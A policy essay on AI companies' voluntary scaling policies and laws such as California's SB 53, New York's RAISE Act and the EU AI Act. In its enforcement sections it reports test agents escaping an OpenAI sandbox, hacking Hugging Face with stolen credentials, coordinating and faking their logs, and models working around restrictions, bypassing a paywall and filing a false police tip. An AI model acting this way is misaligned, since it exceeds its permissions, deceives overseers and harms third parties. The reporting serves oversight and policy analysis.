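About a dozen AI companies have adopted voluntary if-then policies since 2023. Each company writes its own limit, measures whether it has reached it, and decides whether to stop. It can also rewrite the policy as the limit approaches. Krill ships, by comparison, report their own catches, but governments wrote the limit and CCAMLR closed the fishery. Anthropic has published far more than the other companies about how its policy worked in practice. Much of that account comes from Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite and has personal and financial ties to the company, which he disclosed in his primer.

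### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company defined capability levels, listed the safeguards each would need, and promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. It later described the policy as a promise to the public "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, as quoted by GovAI.

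A footnote at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, the company widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Governments helped spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This was as broad as Anthropic's promise, but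 each company chose its own thresholds, and the signatories created no body to enforce them. By early 2026, GovAI counted 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic.

Anthropic found its policy hard to follow exactly, even before the safeguards became very expensive. In October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and changed the policy to allow more flexibility, removing the fixed buffer and extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

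The lapses were small, but the buffer had been central to the original design. Anthropic replaced it with a promise to estimate informally how further development would affect its models' capabilities.

Two revisions in 2025 loosened the policy further. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. On 14 May, about a week before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons attacks it feared would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had promised to delay until it met the standard, and it was free to change the standard just before the standard took effect.

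### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are structured like Anthropic's policy. The table compares their thresholds for two dangers with those in Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
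| OpenAI | A model gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in making a known threat | "High": every researcher in effect gains a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | A model helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
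| Anthropic | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Models can replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of automation |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability level, and during development for models that reach its Critical level. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, so it can notice when a model is approaching a dangerous level.

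In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It made a similar precautionary decision about hacking in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Both companies released the models with added safeguards, such as filters and closer monitoring, and neither announced a halt to development.

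Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 followed the same pattern. These companies all acted on evidence that fell short of proof, which is to the credit of their frameworks. But each company could provide the safeguards and still offer its product, so these decisions do not show what a company would do if a threshold required safeguards it could not build in time.

### What the pledge achieved inside Anthropic

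Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The company's researchers developed classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. He believes they prioritised this work largely because of the policy.

Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap and fast to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that other companies selling access to Claude used the same protections. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. The policy created pressure by publicly declaring a goal, and according to Karnofsky, it also helped by giving a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of following decisions across departments.

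Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky has since seen staff hesitate to change the classifiers because they would have to explain the changes in the next update. But he remains "pretty uncertain" whether protection against this narrow set of misuses was worth all the effort.

The protection also had a large gap. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). This was less dangerous than switching off the classifiers for everyone, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public. Still, during those months the company fell short of the achievement Karnofsky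 described, which was getting every part of a large company to use the same safeguard.

Karnofsky considered the effect on security mixed. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because the files are very large. He thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many ordinary security improvements. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a weaker standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the new limits.

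### Goals that no company could meet alone

The next safety levels were much harder to prepare for. Anthropic had never defined them fully, but staff understood that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps stop state-backed users from jailbreaking its models. RAND wrote that its highest level of security was "currently not possible" to achieve and would probably require help from the national security community. Yet Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years.

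Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar. The threat of delay achieves little when no realistic amount of work would prevent it, and planning suffered as a result. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements did not apply soon.

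It also gave the company a reason not to find that a threshold had been crossed. Such a finding could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky expected it to do the public little good, because other developers would continue. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a borderline judgement can look much the same whether or not it was made under pressure.

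Under Anthropic's policy in early February 2026, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold from its policy.

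Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the report, because it did much of the safety analysis without waiting for a finding. But the case also shows why a company's findings about itself can be least reliable when they carry the heaviest consequences. The World Bank's pandemic bonds avoided this problem because an independent firm made the finding.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. The company gave the same reason as for the escape clause, that careless developers would take the lead if only careful ones paused.

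The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
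| AI significantly helps expert-backed teams to make new and far more destructive weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument about well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
| AI systems have enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
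| AI automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test models' goals and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The columns differ only slightly in the first row, where Anthropic already had most of the safeguards, but very widely in the last. A company following only its own plan could do the security research, find that it still could not resist a state-backed thief, and continue development.

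Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that meets the last threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at or near that threshold can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protection. But neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

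Two kinds of document partly replaced the old promise. The first is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose any important departure from the practices it described last time. If Anthropic decides to proceed with a dangerous model partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model at the last threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions.

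The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company promises to grade its own progress and to avoid weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky expects such goals to motivate staff more than the old requirements, which were out of reach.

He has some early evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to find them. However, protection against jailbreaks was already the old policy's main success. The security goal Anthropic completed in April was to launch research projects, which is much easier than securing its model weights against a state.

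### Revising the threshold

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and two of the revisions changed its definition.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the speed at which AI improves, which is a much harder test. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit three times as effective, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means two such gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain, which doubling researchers' productivity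 would not necessarily produce.

The July version, 3.4, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

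Because the threshold compares progress with past progress, AI could double the speed of research without meeting it. Suppose good ideas became harder to find, enough to halve the speed of progress, but AI tools kept it steady. Research would then be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the trend might simply continue in that case, whereas the threshold is meant to detect AI development that keeps speeding itself up.

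The other changes strengthened outside oversight but narrowed access inside the company. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began requiring a public notice of every redaction, but stopped promising to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It must now show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

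### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. METR (2026) found that a survey of staff who used the model was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed partly because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

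The second report, published in August, was less reassuring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had come close to the maximum score on its best tests. It also revised its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons in light of the classifier gap.

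In the August Risk Report, the company had to disclose departures from its previous account, and it revealed an embarrassing failure that outsiders would have struggled to discover. This shows that Risk Reports can be useful, but disclosing the failure later did not make up for missing it when it began.

### A threshold met by expectation

By summer, Anthropic was close to its threshold for automated research. In August, it reported that AI progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

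Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in about two weeks it filed three versions of its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to investors:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to identify an acceleration in time before |
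| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements could be true, because the determination was about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement was about a single model.

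Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in its definition, because by the time tests show that progress has doubled, the models responsible already exist. But a trigger that depends on expected progress relies partly on forecasting, which if-then commitments were supposed to make less necessary. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The filing also does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

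Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's plan requires it to pursue the security, monitoring and testing work in the last row of the table above, and to submit its Risk Reports on that work to external review. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4 when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

The closest equivalent threshold in the policy in force a year earlier would have required security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach only by pausing or something close to it. If Karnofsky is right, companies will be more candid about a finding when it has milder consequences for them, and Anthropic did announce this one less than nine months after dropping the promise to pause. But critics can point to the same sequence, because Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise shortly before it might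 have applied. Both explanations may be right. The definition had also changed, so nobody can be sure that the old threshold would have been met.

### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone might have joined the company, or opposed stricter regulation, because they believed Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were late. A promise of this kind is most valuable when keeping it requires sacrifice, so cancelling it to avoid the sacrifice removes most of its value.

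Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals did not adopt similar limits. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was more binding. But he thought that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do things that do not improve safety, and that people should judge a revision on its merits. In his view, a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have encouraged its competitors and made the company look alarmist.

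He also gave two reasons why Anthropic did not simply keep the old policy and use its exception when the time came. Until then, the company would have been working from two incompatible safety plans. He also expected that invoking the exception in the grey zone would teach other developers that they could abandon a commitment once it became inconvenient.

These replies make a good case for changing the policy, but they only partly answer Mowshowitz. People can reasonably rely on a promise even if its terms allow changes, especially when the company knows how they understand it. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, a year before Anthropic announced it. Meanwhile, outsiders kept judging the company by a policy that one of its main advisers wanted to replace.

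Researchers at GovAI were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They were less troubled than some critics that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, because they had already doubted it would pause. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and offer more transparency, and they preferred the last option. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

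Mowshowitz later wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This is compatible with his complaint about the pause, since a company can break one promise and do well on another. He still wanted more outside scrutiny, and noted that the trust had not used its new power to request an external review of the August report.

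### What the record leaves open about law

A law could remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping the promise, because its competitors would have to stop too. Anthropic wrote that the best way to implement its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. GovAI thought the company's reasoning required it to campaign harder for stronger regulation.

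EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to propose policies on the speed of AI research as well as the release of dangerous models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The record since 2023 gives little reason to rely on developers' willingness when they would lose a lot by holding back.

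But a law would not solve every problem that Anthropic encountered. If nobody knows how to protect model weights from the strongest states, a law that requires such protection at a certain threshold in effect requires a halt there. Officials would then be under pressure not to find that a model had crossed the threshold, much as Anthropic's staff were. Definitions are also harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy. If a legislature had copied the February 2026 threshold for automated research, lawyers could have argued for years over an ambiguity that Anthropic fixed in five weeks.

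Companies' voluntary practices may also lead to weaker laws than Karnofsky once hoped. He originally expected governments to find it easier to require ambitious safeguards if companies had agreed on them. He now thinks that policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice slows the industry down, and that they are much more willing to require what companies already do. If he is right, pledges can make it easier to pass laws on testing, reporting and filters, but not laws requiring a pause, because no company has ever carried one out.

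The record is most encouraging on disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, but Anthropic can still withdraw it. The company announced its most important threshold finding in a prospectus, where securities law penalizes misleading investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The filings do not explain why Anthropic revised its wording, so the law may not have caused the admission. Still, the public learned of it from a document governed by a legal duty to inform investors rather than by a safety pledge.

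## What do transparency-first laws require, and what have they revealed?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies an idea from securities law to AI safety. The state can fine the largest developers for misleading the public about catastrophic risks or breaking safety rules they wrote themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

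### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

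| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Every frontier developer | By release |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | By release |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
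| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | At all times |

SB 53 requires both large and smaller developers to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones.

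Neither the computing figure nor the revenue figure measures what a model can do. A developer has the same duties for a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations as for a dangerous one, and none for a smaller model that is good at hacking. A start-up with little revenue and a very dangerous frontier model would have to publish its web address, the model's release date and the languages it supports, but no assessment of the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold by October 2025.

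The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. It told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but kept the power to make those changes.

### Rules the company writes itself

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

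A large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects related to these risks. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards should apply when a model reaches one.

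SB 53 makes voluntary if-then commitments partly enforceable by requiring developers to comply with the frameworks they write. Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model that can plan a serious cyberattack until it has installed a certain monitoring system. If the company releases such a model without the system, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the company would have faced only criticism.

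The company can still weaken the commitment. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission, and the statute does not require it to publish before acting under the new rules. The company must still cover all ten subjects and cannot lie about its reasons, but "we now think this safeguard is unnecessary" would be a lawful justification if the company reasonably believed it.

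A company can also choose which of its promises to put in the binding document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It is unclear whether Anthropic's promise to pause was legally binding under SB 53 in the eight weeks before the company dropped it. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

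The fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it. A company that broke its rules many times might owe much more, but the statute doesn't explain how to count violations. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost most large developers more than the fine.

### Which incidents count

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

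- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

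Only the last kind of incident can happen without anyone being harmed. The table of triggers at the start placed reported incidents before observed harm because it counted near misses as incidents, but SB 53 doesn't count most of them.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators narrowed the definition after lobbying by the technology industry, so that companies must report hacks only if they cause physical harm. The statute's whistleblower provisions still use broader wording, which counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it damages property. The law can therefore protect a safety employee whose job is to prevent such thefts, although the company need not report the theft.

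That protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done in response. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

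Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, but the first is not due until January 2027. An incident reported in February 2026 could therefore still be unknown to the public that December.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The final act requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures, but omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After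 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amendments also define "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and large developers will help pay for the oversight. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

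The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category because of their capabilities or reach. Developers of models in this category must test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

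A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. As under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels. But signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, to send the Commission a report on the model, and in most cases to use independent evaluators. A signatory that drops its own promise to pause therefore still has a conditional one under the Code, though it decides which risks are acceptable.

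| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Independent evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
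| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since 2 August 2026, so Europe has much less experience with enforcement than with the duties themselves.

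### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming model that OpenAI had, as a precaution, treated as High capability in hacking.

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with dangerous hacking skills could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning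 in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI's reply depended on measuring long-range autonomy, but the company had no definitive test for it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

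A company that writes its own rule has an advantage in this kind of dispute because it can say what it meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, though it instructs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. Without a ruling, developers have little reason to write precise commitments, because vague ones are harder to break.

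The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The episode still shows some value in compulsory publication, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report and identify a possible breach within days. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53 required them, so the law did not produce this evidence, but it gave the mismatch possible legal consequences.

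### An attack that nobody had to report

A much more serious event came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials.

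Many AI agents, copies of models that act on their own over many steps, carried out the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that around 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI connected it to its own test only days later.

Experts had struggled to make officials take this kind of attack seriously while it was still a forecast. But on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was plainly right on three of the four definitions, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

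The law's definition of deception is harder to dismiss. It excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED was therefore too broad in describing the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Later in August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published an investigation which found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

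To count, the deception would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that agents able to escape a sandbox, hide their tracks and attack a company together had demonstrated this, or that they were trying to cheat on a test and were far from causing 50 deaths. The statute gives no method for deciding, and the developer makes the first judgement. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

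California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but under one reading of SB 53, the company whose models carried out the hack did not have to report it. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reported that the researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The researchers' report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which is what matters legally under SB 53.

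### What enforcement uncovered

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead. SB 53 could still play a role, because an unfair-competition claim in California can be based on the breach of another statute. The older laws also let the state ask a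 court to order changes, whereas SB 53 provides only fines for a company that breaks its framework.

The complaint's most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents and answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has not yet presented its side in court, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial deviation to a serious attack. But if the figure is roughly right, it gives some idea of how much SB 53's definition leaves out. The figure also came from an investigation with legal powers, which began only because one incident was too public to ignore.

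ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, predicted this weakness before the law took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the first year, a watchdog raised the alleged breach in February and the victim discovered the July attack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

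### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed several smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

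A group of non-profits cited the tip in a November lawsuit against five AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists a case in which a model bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's vote counts.

| Part of SB 53's definition | The false tip | The Georgia vote data |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights, causing injury | No | No |
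| Catastrophic harm | No | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| Deceiving the developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | The model misled the police, not Anthropic | No sign of it in the complaint |

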